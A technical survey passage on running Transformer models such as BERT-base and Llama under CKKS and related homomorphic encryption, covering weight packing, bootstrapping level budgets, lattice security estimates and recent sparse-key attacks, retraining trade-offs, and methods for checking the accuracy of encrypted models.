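In a second set of measurements, rotations took 5.52 of the 7.34 seconds spent on encrypted products, but only 0.70 of the 36.76 seconds spent on products with known weights. Packing and encoding the weights took 28.02 seconds of the latter. Packing, which arranges the weights in slot order, took 11 seconds, and encoding, which turns them into polynomials, took 17.

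The server needs 425,984 encoded weight polynomials for each layer. In Fan and colleagues' adaptation, each polynomial depends on the weights in it, the input ciphertext it multiplies, the output it contributes to, whether it belongs to the real or the imaginary part, and how far it has been shifted. The server can reuse a polynomial only if all of these match. It also can't store all the polynomials in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Even with a single 60-bit prime, each takes half a megabyte, so one layer would need at least 223 gigabytes, compared with about 0.44 gigabytes for the layer's weights in half precision.

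Themis, Fan and colleagues' own packing, reuses encoded weights across input ciphertexts. Every token is multiplied by the same weight matrix, so one encoded diagonal works for all the ciphertexts if they have the same layout and differ only in which tokens they hold. Compared with a diagonal packing without reuse, Themis encodes a sixteenth as many weights for the query, key and value projections and the feed-forward expansion, and an eighth as many for the other two projections. The sixteenth is consistent with a 128-token input to Llama-3-8B filling 16 ciphertexts. In attention, Themis lays out the scores so that softmax can use them directly and the product with the values can use softmax's output directly, as in MOAI.

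The gains in layer 0 were large, and the encrypted products improved by an even greater factor than the others:

| Step | THOR-style packing, seconds | Themis, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Packing and encoding weights | 30.33 | 1.07 |
| Evaluating products with known weights | 10.03 | 4.25 |
| Rescaling their results | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Query-key scores | 9.88 | 0.34 |
| Attention weights times values | 2.38 | 0.46 |

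In a direct comparison, Themis cut the time for all of layer 16 from THOR's 60.87 seconds to 11.12. Fan and colleagues note that each packing ran with its own computational routines, so the speed-up reflects both the packing and the routines. Moon and colleagues designed THOR for BERT-base, and the THOR times here come from Fan and colleagues' adaptation of it to a model more than 70 times the size.

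Park and colleagues faced the same storage problem in the attention between private and public tokens. They store one encoded copy of each public matrix and make the shifted versions when needed by rotating the encoded polynomial and masking it, which is much faster than encoding each version from scratch. They also give both the polynomial and the mask a scale of √Δ, so their product has the normal scale Δ and needs no rescaling.

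### Waiting for memory

Reusing encoded weights also reduces the data that the processor has to read from memory, and moving data limits the speed of CKKS more than arithmetic does. Garimella and colleagues found that the basic CKKS operations move around ten bytes to or from main memory for every 64-bit integer operation. Their 48 cores at 2.4 gigahertz could perform about 115 billion operations per second by their measure, but would need over a terabyte per second of memory bandwidth to sustain that rate. Server processors typically get a few hundred gigabytes per second.

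The ratio was lower for ciphertexts with more levels. Most of the traffic in multiplications and rotations comes from reading the large evaluation keys used in key switching, so faster arithmetic units would help little. Reading fewer or smaller keys, or reusing data while it is still in the processor's cache, could help a lot.

Some of the memory traffic comes from how Garimella and colleagues set up the test. They assumed that inputs and rotation keys are never already in the processor's own memory, so they counted every use as traffic. They also switched off vector instructions, which lowered the peak speed. With those instructions on, the cores would have been waiting for memory even more of the time. They conclude that encrypted Transformers need alternatives to storing data in slots.

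### Numbers in the coefficients

One alternative is to write the numbers directly into the coefficients of the plaintext polynomial, instead of encoding them as its values at certain points. Multiplying by a known matrix then becomes ordinary matrix multiplication on the numbers inside the ciphertexts. A toy scheme without noise shows why. Numbers wrap around at 100, the secret is s = 3, and a message m is encrypted as a pair (b, a) with b = m − a·s:

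- The message 5 with a = 20 gives b = 5 − 60 = −55, which wraps around to 45.
- The message 7 with a = 11 gives b = 7 − 33 = −26, which wraps around to 74.
- To compute 2·5 + 7, the server takes the same combination of the pairs: b = 2·45 + 74 = 164, which wraps around to 64, and a = 2·20 + 11 = 51.
- The client decrypts 64 + 51·3 = 217, which wraps around to 17, the right answer.

With many ciphertexts, the server can stack the b parts into a matrix B and the a parts into a matrix A. Decryption computes M = B + A·S, where S is built from the secret key. Multiplying both sides by the weights W gives WM = WB + (WA)·S, so WB and WA together encrypt WM. The server computes them as two ordinary matrix products modulo a large number, with no rotations. *Plaintext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication and FHE Bootstrapping* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2024) develops several algorithms of this kind for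 different matrix sizes. The server can run them with BLAS libraries, the highly optimised matrix software used throughout scientific computing. Bae and colleagues multiplied two 256×256 matrices, one encrypted and one known, in 0.31 seconds on a single processor thread.

The nonlinear functions still need the numbers in slots, and converting between slots and coefficients uses levels. Bootstrapping already includes both conversions, so the server can move the numbers into the coefficients, multiply by the weights when the ciphertext is almost out of levels and therefore small, and then run the rest of the bootstrap, which puts the numbers back into slots. Bae and colleagues reported 41% higher throughput for this combined procedure than for existing methods of bootstrapping alone.

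Park and colleagues use the method for all of Llama's products with known weights. A ciphertext polynomial has 65,536 coefficients but the private prompt has only 128 tokens, so they first convert the ciphertexts to a format with polynomials of degree 256. For the attention between private and public tokens, they keep the numbers in slots, because this very wide step has no levels to spare for the conversions.

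With eight RTX 4090 graphics processors, one layer of Llama-2-7B took 2.66 seconds, including 0.56 seconds for the feed-forward part and 1.51 for attention. The Llama-3-8B results are easier to compare with Themis. On four of these processors, the feed-forward part of Llama-3-8B took 0.92 seconds, or about 3.7 seconds of total processor time, while Themis took 4.3 seconds on a single H100. We can't tell from this comparison which method is better, because the processors differ and the two figures may not cover the same steps. Fan and colleagues did not test coefficient encoding because their software library lacked a complete implementation of the conversions.

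*Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication* (Park, 2025) extends the idea to two encrypted matrices. Its method also reduces the work to ordinary matrix products, and multiplies two encrypted 4,096×4,096 matrices in 85.2 seconds on one processor thread. It works best on large matrices, but attention needs many small products in parallel, so Park and colleagues chose JKLS for Llama. They ruled out the algorithm in *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) because it needs one of the two matrices in a different encryption format. *Fast Batch Matrix Multiplication in Ciphertexts* (Cheon, Kang and Lee, 2025) gives an algorithm for many products at once, which Park and colleagues suggest could speed up attention.

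### A scheme with built-in matrix products

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Gentry and Lee, 2025) introduces GL, a scheme whose ciphertexts hold batches of matrices. GL supports matrix multiplication directly, as CKKS supports slot-by-slot multiplication. It also supports addition, entrywise multiplication and transposition. Multiplying two encrypted matrices takes four matrix products of ciphertext elements, the same number of products as a slot-by-slot multiplication in CKKS. The server doesn't need to convert between slots and coefficients first.

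Bootstrapping spends much of its time moving numbers from coefficients to slots and back. Both moves are multiplications by known matrices. In *Efficient Bootstrapping in Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic*, Crockett, Gentry and colleagues (2026) write these multiplications as GL's built-in matrix products, which reduces the key switches in each step to a small constant number.

GL's ciphertexts, encoded weights and evaluation keys are so large that a direct implementation would need terabytes of graphics memory even for small language models, according to *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026). The Terrazzo system fits BERT-base on a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. After each bootstrap, it keeps the data in a compact form, so the nonlinear functions never need the full ciphertexts in memory. It stores the weights at their unencrypted size and expands them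 only as needed, which avoids the storage problem that Fan and colleagues had with THOR's packing. The server can also process slices of a GL ciphertext independently, and Terrazzo works on groups of slices small enough to fit in the processor's cache.

On an RTX 5090, Terrazzo averages 7.04 seconds per text when it processes 256 texts together. A full batch therefore takes about half an hour, and someone who sends a single text would have to wait that long for the answer.

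## Choosing encryption parameters and placing bootstraps

A Transformer block uses up levels on its polynomials and matrix products, and the encryption parameters determine how many levels are available. MOAI's scaling factor is 2⁴⁶, so each level takes up 46 bits of the modulus. A longer modulus gives more levels, but it also makes the encryption easier to break unless the ring degree N grows too, which makes every operation slower.

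### Why a longer modulus is less secure

To break CKKS, an attacker has to solve the ring learning-with-errors (ring-LWE) problem, which means finding the secret key s from a and b = −a·s + e. This is a system of N linear equations in N unknowns, and the error e makes each equation slightly wrong. Without the errors, elimination would solve the system. The errors usually have a standard deviation of about 3.2 whatever the modulus, so a longer modulus makes them smaller relative to the other numbers and the problem easier to solve. A higher ring degree makes it harder by adding unknowns.

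Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, in *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, calculated the longest modulus that is safe at each ring degree. Their figures, in bits, are for keys whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| Ring degree | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 430 | 297 | 230 |
| 32,768 | 868 | 597 | 462 |
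| 65,536 | 1,747 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,866 |

MOAI uses a ring degree of 65,536 and a modulus of 1,743 bits, four bits below the limit for its security level. Raising its security to 192 bits would shorten the modulus by 544 bits, a loss of almost twelve levels.

Doubling the ring degree to 131,072 would make room for 38 more levels of 46 bits. However, every operation would take more than twice as long because the polynomials would be twice as long, and a full-size ciphertext would also have twice as many primes, growing from 29 to 115 megabytes. The number of slots would double too, which helps a server that processes large batches but not a user waiting for one answer.

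The limit also covers the auxiliary modulus, which the server needs only for key switching. Splitting the ciphertext into more pieces during a key switch shortens this modulus and leaves more bits for levels, but it makes key switching slower and the evaluation keys larger, both roughly in proportion to the number of pieces.

### How cryptographers estimate 128-bit security

Parameters offer 128-bit security if every known attack would take at least about as much computation as trying all the keys of a 128-bit cipher. Designers estimate this level rather than prove it, usually by running the Lattice Estimator, an open-source program that calculates the running time of many attacks. The fastest attack sets the security level.

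A security estimate depends heavily on which attacks it includes. Walter, in *Estimating the Security of Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, ran the program on an example with 1,024 unknowns and a 25-bit modulus. It estimated that the six attacks would take between 2¹¹⁰ and 2¹⁴⁶ operations, so the example has 110-bit security. The fastest was a hybrid attack, which guesses part of the key and solves the smaller problem that remains. Without the hybrid attacks, the estimate would have been almost 130 bits. When Walter increased the modulus to 82 bits and the number of unknowns to 4,096, security stayed about the same, at 114 bits, but a different attack was the fastest.

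These estimates assume that the attacker sees only ciphertexts and public keys, since decrypted results can make other attacks possible.

### What a bootstrap uses up

A bootstrap uses levels to move the coefficients into slots, to remove the unwanted multiples of the small modulus q₀ with an approximate sine wave, and to move the numbers back. Bossuat and colleagues give two sample settings for a ring degree of 65,536, using the software libraries Lattigo and OpenFHE:

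| | Lattigo | OpenFHE |
|---|---|---|
| Levels for moving coefficients into slots | 3 | 3 |
| Levels for the approximate sine | 12 | 13 |
| Levels for moving the numbers back | 4 | 3 |
| Levels left for the model | 10, of 35 bits each | 6, of 58 bits each |
| Precision | 15.9 bits | 12.0 bits |

Both bootstraps use 19 levels. They leave about 350 bits for the model, less than a quarter of the ciphertext modulus.

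The server could make each move between coefficients and slots with a single matrix multiplication, which would use one level but need about 360 rotations for 32,768 slots. Splitting the matrix into three simpler ones uses three levels but only a few dozen rotations.

The sine takes the most levels because it has to cover every multiple of q₀ that might appear. Each multiple comes from a sum of random terms, one for each non-zero coefficient of the secret key, so the typical size is √(h/12), where h is the number of non-zero coefficients. An ordinary key has about 43,700 non-zero coefficients, which gives a typical size of 60. The two settings cover multiples up to 512, and about one bootstrap in 200 billion would exceed that.

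A sparse key has far fewer non-zero coefficients. With 192 of them, the multiples have a typical size of 4, and the same safety margin requires covering them only up to about 34. Each squaring uses one level and doubles the range of a cosine, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, so a range 15 times narrower saves about four levels. Many bootstrapping designs use sparse keys for this reason.

Bootstrapping also needs more precision when the encrypted values are large. The sine's relative error grows with the square of its input, so doubling a value loses two bits of relative precision. Park and colleagues reduce the loss to one bit per doubling by scaling each slot down before the bootstrap. The largest matrix-product output they measured in the original Llama, 310, would still lose eight of 12 bits. With the prefix and rotated weights, the largest is 4.74, which loses about two.

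The alternative is to make the bootstrap more precise. The server can bootstrap once, compute the remaining error, and bootstrap that error too, but this takes at least one extra bootstrap each time.

### A level budget for one BERT-base block

In MOAI, Zhang and colleagues report the levels before and after each step of a block. The ciphertext counts below follow from MOAI's packing, which puts the values of one feature for 256 texts in each ciphertext. The times are per text on an Nvidia H200, summed over all 12 blocks.

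| Step | Level before and after | Ciphertexts produced | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 15 → 14 | 2,304 | 10.2 |
| Query-key scores | 14 → 13 | 1,536 | 8.55 |
| Softmax | 13 → 3 | 1,536 | 0.74 |
| Attention weights times values | 3 → 2 | 768 | 0.26 |
| Output projection | 2 → 1 | 768 | 0.41 |
| **Bootstrap** | 1 → 21 | 768 | 26.1 |
| First normalisation | 21 → 1 | 768 | 0.05 |
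| **Bootstrap** | 1 → 21, lowered to 10 | 768 | 26.2 |
| Feed-forward expansion | 10 → 9 | 3,072 | 12.7 |
| GELU | 9 → 2 | 3,072 | 1.38 |
| Feed-forward reduction | 2 → 1 | 768 | 2.5 |
| **Bootstrap** | 1 → 21 | 768 | 26.1 |
| Second normalisation | 21 → 1 | 768 | 0.05 |
| **Bootstrap** | 1 → 21, lowered to 15 | 768 | 26.07 |

The block uses 14 levels for attention, 9 for the feed-forward layer and 20 for each of the two normalisations, or 63 in total. Each bootstrap provides 20 usable levels, so the block needs at least four bootstraps.

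The four bootstraps restore 80 levels, but the server discards 17 of them to make the matrix products faster. The feed-forward expansion and reduction multiply by the same number of weights, but the expansion starts at level 10 and takes five times as long as the reduction, which starts at level 2. In attention, the encrypted product with the values takes about 9% more rotations than the encrypted product that computes the query-key scores, but it runs 33 times faster because it starts at level 3 instead of 14.

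### Bootstrapping where there are few ciphertexts

MOAI places all four bootstraps where the block has only 768 ciphertexts. There would be four times as many to bootstrap after the feed-forward expansion, and twice as many for the attention scores.

Softmax would force such a bootstrap if the server computed it directly. Zhang and colleagues need 20 levels for an accurate softmax: eight for the exponential, eleven for the division and one for the final multiplication. The attention half of the block would then use 24 levels, more than a bootstrap provides. However, the division applies only to the row sums, which fill one ciphertext per head. MOAI bootstraps these 12 ciphertexts before the division, and softmax then uses only ten levels of the 1,536 ciphertexts that hold the scores. This adds 12 bootstraps to the 3,072 the block already needs.

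The same approach might work for normalisation. The inverse square root uses most of its 20 levels, and the server computes it on a single ciphertext of variances while the other 768 ciphertexts are not in use. If the server bootstrapped the variances separately, each normalisation might use only two or three levels of the main ciphertexts. The block would then need two full rounds of bootstrapping instead of four. The matrix products would start about three levels higher and take longer, and the bootstrap would add an error to the variances, which would matter most for small variances, where the inverse square root is steepest.

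Adding bootstraps can sometimes save time. Park and colleagues place them so that the large matrix products run on ciphertexts with very few levels. They found that a matrix product and a bootstrap take comparable time for the private part of the prompt, so the extra bootstraps are worthwhile there. They are not worthwhile for the much wider attention between private and public tokens.

### When a lower degree doesn't remove a bootstrap

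Lowering a polynomial's degree saves multiplications, but it may not reduce the number of levels used. Degrees 64 through 127 all take seven levels, and degree 63 takes six.

Saving levels may not remove a bootstrap either. If MOAI replaced its seven-level GELU with MPCFormer's one-level quadratic, the feed-forward layer would use three levels instead of nine. The block would still need four bootstraps, because each normalisation uses a full level budget and needs a bootstrap before and after it. The only gain would be faster feed-forward products, since the expansion could start at level 4 instead of 10. A function that uses fewer levels removes a bootstrap only if it brings a chain of steps within the budget. With a 20-level softmax, the attention half is four levels over budget, so saving four levels there would remove a bootstrap.

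As the matrix products get faster, bootstrapping takes up a larger share of the total time. On an A100, it accounts for about 54% of the time in THOR and 80% in MOAI, even though MOAI spends fewer seconds on it.

Xiao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping is All You Need*, instead use a short modulus, bootstrap often, and do as much useful computation as possible in each bootstrap. Like LEAF, they use functional bootstrapping to compute the nonlinear functions. They also merge the model's matrix product into the step that moves numbers from slots to coefficients, because two multiplications by known matrices can be combined into one. Their system took 349.5 seconds and exchanged 16.1 megabytes of data, compared with 662.3 seconds and 48.3 megabytes for the best earlier system.

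### The 2026 attacks on sparse keys

Sparse keys are easier to attack by guessing part of the key. With a ring degree of 65,536 and a key with 192 non-zero coefficients, an attacker who picks 1,000 positions and guesses that they are all zero is right about 5% of the time. For an ordinary key, the chance is practically zero. Bossuat and colleagues left sparse keys out of their tables because the Lattice Estimator did not cover many of the attacks that exploit them.

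They also treated ring-LWE as no easier than the same problem without a ring, because nobody knew how to use the ring's structure in an attack. In *Careful with the Ring*, Hou and Jiang (2026) use that structure to speed up both the guessing and the solving in a hybrid attack on sparse keys, and show that the gain can grow in proportion to the ring degree. A likely reason is that multiplying the equations by X shifts the key's coefficients by one place, so one ciphertext gives the attacker many related problems, and a correct guess on any one of them is enough.

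On small test problems that others had already broken, their attack was 17 to 114 times faster than the best earlier method. They also estimated its effect on 16 sparse-key parameter sets from five papers published between 2022 and 2025. The attack improved on the best earlier one by up to 13 bits, and 12 of the 16 sets fell below 128-bit security. Another team found similar results independently, and the two teams published a joint paper at CRYPTO 2026.

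*An Improved Hybrid Dual Attack on LWE with Sparse Secrets* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves a different attack. Against this attack, an accelerated version of BGV, a scheme for exact integers, has up to 18 bits less security than claimed.

Nobody can carry out these attacks at full size today. A 13-bit improvement in the attacks would reduce a parameter set with exactly 128-bit security to 115 bits, and a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would still need over a billion years for 2¹¹⁵ of them. However, the safety margin is smaller than designers promised, and further improvements would reduce it more.

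The AI-assisted lattice results published by late August 2026 do not weaken ring-LWE in practice, according to cryptographer Chris Peikert and the hosts of Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026). They say the new shortest-vector algorithms leave security estimates unchanged and a claimed quantum attack appears to have failed.

### Which encrypted Transformers are affected

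Park and colleagues' encrypted Llama uses a sparse key. They chose its parameters for 128-bit security, but published them in January 2026, a month before Hou and Jiang posted their attack. Hou and Jiang did not test this system, so its security needs a new estimate, which will depend on how many non-zero coefficients the key has.

MOAI probably uses a sparse key too, at least during bootstrapping. Its 20 usable levels take up 920 bits of the 1,743-bit modulus, leaving 823 bits for everything else. A 19-level bootstrap like the two above would need 874 bits even at 46 bits per level, so MOAI's bootstrap must be shallower. If the key is sparse throughout, the 1,747-bit limit doesn't apply, and the system may fall short of 128 bits of security even without the new attack. Zhang and colleagues based their modulus on an older standard whose tables stop at a ring degree of 32,768.

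The fix with the least overhead may be to use the sparse key only briefly. The server keeps ciphertexts under an ordinary key, switches them to the sparse key just before a bootstrap, and switches them back after raising the modulus. The sparse key protects only data with a very short modulus, which is much harder to attack. This takes two extra key switches but no extra levels, and Lattigo supports it by default. Designers would still have to check the sparse key against the new attacks.

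A second option is a less sparse key. Doubling the number of non-zero coefficients widens the range over which the sine must be approximated by a factor of about 1.4, which uses roughly half a level more. An ordinary key would use about four more levels than a key with 192 non-zero coefficients.

Shortening the modulus also raises security. In Bossuat and colleagues' table, security is roughly inversely proportional to the modulus length, so regaining 13 bits means shortening the modulus by about 10%, which would be almost four levels for MOAI. This estimate is rough because the table assumes ordinary keys. With 16 levels left, MOAI's normalisation would no longer fit between two bootstraps, so the server would have to bootstrap the variances separately or use a less accurate inverse square root.

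## Deciding whether to retrain, and checking accuracy

Normalisation and softmax use most of the levels in a BERT-base block, and a model's owner can save many of them by changing the model instead of the encryption. The owner can keep the trained weights and approximate every function closely, swap in functions that use fewer levels and train the model a little more, or start from a model designed to run on encrypted data.

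### Keeping the trained weights

Close approximation requires the weights, a way to record the values inside the model, and some unlabelled text for calibration, but no training. NEXUS, THOR, MOAI and both encrypted Llama systems work this way. Each fine-tuned copy of a model needs its own calibration, because input ranges can differ a lot between copies.

Keeping the original functions requires more multiplicative depth, and therefore more bootstrapping. Zhang and colleagues, who built MOAI, found that BERT-base took 284 seconds per text with its original functions and 152 seconds with Powerformer's retrained substitutes, or 46% less. The published times for Powerformer and THOR, which keeps the original functions, differ by a similar 43%.

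Better packing can save as much time as retraining. MOAI with the original functions is faster than Powerformer with its own packing (284 seconds versus 345), but only when MOAI processes 256 texts together.

### Substituting functions and training again

Substitution requires access to the model's gradients, because the weights have to adapt to the new functions. Fine-tuning needs labelled examples for each task. Distillation can work with fewer labels, since the original model supplies the targets, but it needs text similar to what users will send. The owner then has to evaluate the new model from scratch, as with the quadratic GELU.

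Powerformer's substitutes for softmax and normalisation can together use as few as two levels. However, *CGF-Softmax* notes that researchers have mostly tested such substitutes on small models and on tasks with two or three possible answers. BPMax, Powerformer's softmax substitute, hardly affected BERT-base's accuracy but lowered Llama-3.2-1B's by up to six points.

Some problems with a softmax substitute can be identified before any training. *CGF-Softmax* lists properties of softmax that a replacement should keep: the weights are positive, they have the same order as the scores, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Training has to compensate for each property a substitute lacks. BPMax can violate the first and generally violates the last. With c = 5 and p = 7, it gives a score of 2 about 2.9 times the weight of a score of 1. If every score rises by 3, the ratio falls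 to 2.1, whereas softmax gives 2.7 in both cases.

### Starting from a model built for encryption

Training a model from scratch takes a large collection of text and far more computation than fine-tuning, but it lets the designer choose every part of the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a design by Rho and co-workers that fixes the range of each component's output in advance and penalises the model during pre-training when an output falls outside that range. This narrows the intervals the polynomials have to cover.

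The owner may be able to skip the training if a suitable model already exists. ENSI (He et al.) uses BitNet, whose designers chose ternary weights (−1, 0 and 1) to make computation on unencrypted data more efficient. When each ciphertext holds one column of the input, the server can multiply by a ternary matrix using only additions and subtractions. For example, the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) give x₀ − x₂. This multiplication uses no levels, and in He et al.'s tests it was 5.8 to 8.1 times as fast as in NEXUS.

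Ternary weights probably help large models most. Products with known weights take about 18% of MOAI's time on BERT-base but roughly half of the time for a Llama-3-8B layer in Fan and colleagues' system, Themis. However, the owner has to accept a BitNet model's accuracy, which may differ from that of an ordinary model of the same size. ENSI's comparison with unencrypted BitNet does not measure that difference.

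For a public text generator, keeping the weights is the best-supported choice, because almost all the evidence for the substitutes comes from classification. Retraining makes more sense for an organisation that has one classification task, labelled data and many texts to process.

### Published accuracy

Many accuracy figures for "encrypted" models come from simulations that replace functions or add noise but run on unencrypted data. The table marks these as "in the clear". Results are percent accuracy unless labeled perplexity. "CryptoLab Llama" is the system by Park and colleagues, most of whom work at the encryption company CryptoLab.

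| System | Model and test | Original | Converted | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | BERT-base, three classification tasks | | Within 0.5 points of the original | Almost certainly in the clear |
| MOAI | BERT-base on SST-2, QNLI, RTE | 93.9, 90.7, 65.7 | 93.8, 90.5, 65.5 | Encrypted |
| MOAI | Llama-3-8B on SST-2, QNLI, RTE | 94.9, 94.2, 84.2 | 94.5, 93.6, 82.2 | Labelled as encrypted, but doubtful |
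| ELLMo | BERT-tiny on SST-2, MRPC, RTE | | 0 to 1.5% lower | Encrypted |
| ENSI | BitNet with 3 billion parameters on PIQA, COPA, SST | 71.65, 72.12, 56.57 | 65.89, 71.26, 55.08 | Probably in the clear |
| Polynomial Transformer (2023) | 12-layer text generator, perplexity | 16.89 | 18.91 | Probably in the clear |
| CryptoLab Llama | Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, perplexity at 12 bits | 5.49, 6.13 | 5.49, 6.13 | In the clear |
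| Themis | Llama-3-8B, perplexity | 12.67 | 12.79 | In the clear |

Since neither the NEXUS paper nor its code includes the conversions between packing formats, a complete encrypted run can't have produced its accuracy figures.

ENSI similarly reports accuracy for a model with 3 billion parameters but running time for one with 700 million. Its breakdown of the running time also can't describe a complete encrypted run, because it includes bootstrapping only for the single ciphertext that holds each normalisation's mean square. This doesn't restore the data's levels, since multiplying a refreshed ciphertext by an exhausted one gives an exhausted one. By the paper's own counts, each layer uses at least 19 of the 28 available levels, so the data would run out of levels in the second of the model's 16 layers.

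The MOAI figures for BERT-base are the strongest in the table. The three test sets hold about 10,300 texts, which would take 17 days on one H200 at 2.36 minutes per text. The Llama-3-8B row is less certain. Its timing is a sum of separate measurements, and at the reported 225 seconds for an eight-token input the same texts would take 27 days, though most of them are much longer than that. Whatever its source, Llama-3-8B's loss of 2.0 points on RTE is ten times that of BERT-base and hard to call negligible, though Zhang and colleagues do.

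Neither Llama system has a published perplexity from an encrypted run. Fan and colleagues' table has the placeholder "XXX" where that figure should be. They ran one 128-token prompt under encryption three times and got the expected next token each time. The two perplexities for unconverted Llama-3-8B, 6.13 and 12.67, come from different test set-ups, so only the change within each row is informative.

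### Dividing an error budget

An error budget is the total error that a model can tolerate, divided among the sources of error. In an encrypted Transformer, these are mainly the polynomial approximations and the CKKS noise. Reducing the error from one source far below the error from the others wastes levels.

Park and colleagues chose 12 bits based on the simulation described in the first section, which uses fixed-point arithmetic and follows the order of the encrypted operations, including rotations and bootstraps. At 9 bits, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose by 0.2, while Llama-2-7B's barely changed, from 5.49 to 5.51. A budget measured on one model may therefore allow too much error for another, even one of similar size in the same family.

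Fan and colleagues adopted the same figure, 2⁻¹² or about 0.00024, as the largest permitted error of each polynomial. Park and colleagues had tested noise in the arithmetic, not errors in particular functions, so Fan and colleagues checked how much larger the polynomial errors could be. They added a random error, drawn uniformly from −τ to τ, to the outputs of three functions in all 32 layers: the inverse square root in RMSNorm, the exponential in softmax, and SiLU. With τ = 0.00226, about nine times 2⁻¹², perplexity changed by only −0.0016.

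Noise of nearly this size, 2⁻⁹ or 0.00195, clearly harmed Llama-3-8B in the CryptoLab simulation. The results are compatible because that simulation added noise to every operation, while Fan and colleagues added it to three functions. Looser polynomials therefore don't justify a less precise bootstrap. Under Fan and colleagues' parameters, one bootstrap adds an error of about 0.0001, which would be 40% of the original allowance but at most a tenth of the new allowances.

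SiLU was the most useful function to relax because it acts on 14,336 values per token, and its depth determines how many levels the neighbouring matrix products have to carry. Relaxing SiLU alone to an error of 0.0038 cut its summed polynomial degrees over the 32 layers from 2,048 to 998. Fan and colleagues then relaxed the functions one after another, with errors present in all of them, and SiLU's sum fell to 736. The softmax exponential could tolerate an error 13 times the starting value. The tolerances for SiLU and both RMSNorms ended just below the round numbers 0.02 and 0.01, so the search may have stopped at its preset limits before reaching the largest errors the model could tolerate.

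The speedup was small. The relaxed functions took 0.23 seconds per layer instead of 0.49, and a whole layer takes about 11 seconds.

### Why random errors are only a stand-in

Fan and colleagues used random errors because generating new polynomials for every candidate tolerance would have taken too long. They warn that the results only suggest which tolerances to try, and there are several reasons to agree.

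A polynomial makes the same error every time it receives the same input. The error of a minimax polynomial swings between its positive and negative limits as the input grows, so inputs close together get errors of the same sign. On an interval from −13 to 13, neighbouring error peaks near the middle are about 0.6 apart for degree 64 and about 1.7 apart for degree 23. Loosening the tolerance lowers the degree and spaces the peaks further apart, which makes the errors less like random ones.

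When the next matrix product adds up 14,336 values, independent random errors mostly cancel, so their sum is typically only about 120 times as large as one of them. Errors that depend on the inputs may not cancel, and in the worst case their sum is 14,336 times as large. A minimax polynomial's errors are also larger on average than uniformly distributed errors with the same maximum, because its error curve spends much of its length near its peaks. Random errors also leave out the huge errors that a polynomial makes outside its approximation interval.

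The random-error test underestimated how much the real polynomials would reduce accuracy. The search accepted only settings that raised perplexity by no more than 0.001 in that test, but the real polynomials raised it by 0.119. The relaxed tolerances may still be fine, because polynomials with the original 12-bit tolerance raised perplexity by about as much, 0.122. The increase probably comes from something both versions share, such as the inverse square roots in softmax, which stayed at 12 bits throughout.

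The random test also seems too noisy for a limit as strict as 0.001. When Fan and colleagues gave all the functions the same tolerance, 11.6 times the starting value, perplexity rose by 0.047. Their final settings allow larger errors in every function, yet they passed the limit. The outcome must therefore depend heavily on the random draw or on details of the test. Repeating each test with several random draws would show how much the draw matters.

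### Testing a converted model

A good test separates the error of the approximations from the error of the encryption. Fan and colleagues planned theirs around three versions of the model: exact, with polynomials in the clear, and encrypted. A fuller procedure looks like this:

1. Run the exact model on held-out text and save its final outputs and the output of every block. Fix the acceptable differences now, before any encrypted run.
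2. Run the same text in the clear with the polynomials, intervals and constants that the server will use. Any difference from the first run comes from the approximations. Count the texts in which a value leaves its interval.
3. Encrypt a small sample and decrypt the output of every block. The tester holds the secret key, so this is possible in a test even though the server could never do it in service.
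4. Compare each encrypted block with the same block from the second run. The remaining difference comes from CKKS noise, or from mistakes in packing or in the order of operations.

The second run can cover thousands of texts, but the encrypted sample has to be small. At 366 seconds per 128-token prompt, Fan and colleagues' eight test excerpts would take 49 minutes under encryption, and 100,000 tokens would take more than three days.

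Galanopoulos and colleagues' study of DNAGPT, a 12-block Transformer that classifies stretches of DNA, is a good example of careful checking. They first confirmed that their copy of the model worked, with 91.2% accuracy on 22,604 examples of one task, compared with a published 91.5% on a different split of the data. They then wrote an independent version in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and required every block to match the released version to within 2 × 10⁻⁵. This guards against a mistake in the reference, which would otherwise make a faulty encrypted model look correct. Their software also counts the operations in each encrypted block and stops if the count is wrong, so it can't skip a step unnoticed.

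They then encrypted one held-out DNA sequence of 103 tokens and ran all 12 blocks. The relative error was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in any block, and the final label matched. They had set the error limit in advance at 4 × 10⁻², about two million times larger. A bug that shifted every output by 1% would have passed, so a stricter limit would have made a better test.

The study provides little evidence about a server that works alone. Its client computed softmax, GELU and the inverse square roots exactly, and it decrypted and re-encrypted the whole hidden state between blocks, so errors had little chance to build up. The version without client help completed one block, but the keys and other data for a longer run did not fit into 80 gigabytes of graphics memory. The team also acknowledges that a single input can't give an accuracy figure.

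If errors build up, comparing them across blocks shows how. Zhang and colleagues found median errors between 0.01 and 0.03 at the end of BERT-base's first layer, at least 40 times the 12-bit limit, yet accuracy hardly changed. Their errors grew slowly and then levelled off, which is less worrying than a sudden jump in one block. A jump suggests an out-of-range value or a packing mistake.

The tester should also count changed answers, because accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change. On RTE, encryption lowered the accuracy of MOAI's BERT-base by 0.2 percentage points, or about six answers in 3,000, but 42 answers changed. RTE has only two possible answers, so roughly 24 correct answers became wrong and 18 wrong ones became correct.

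### What short classification tests miss

A classifier makes one decision per text, but a text generator chooses a token at every step, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If encryption changed the most likely token about 0.2% of the time, the rate at which it changed MOAI's answers on SST-2, about 63% of 500-token answers would contain at least one changed token, and everything after it could differ. The new text might be just as good, but a classification score doesn't measure that.

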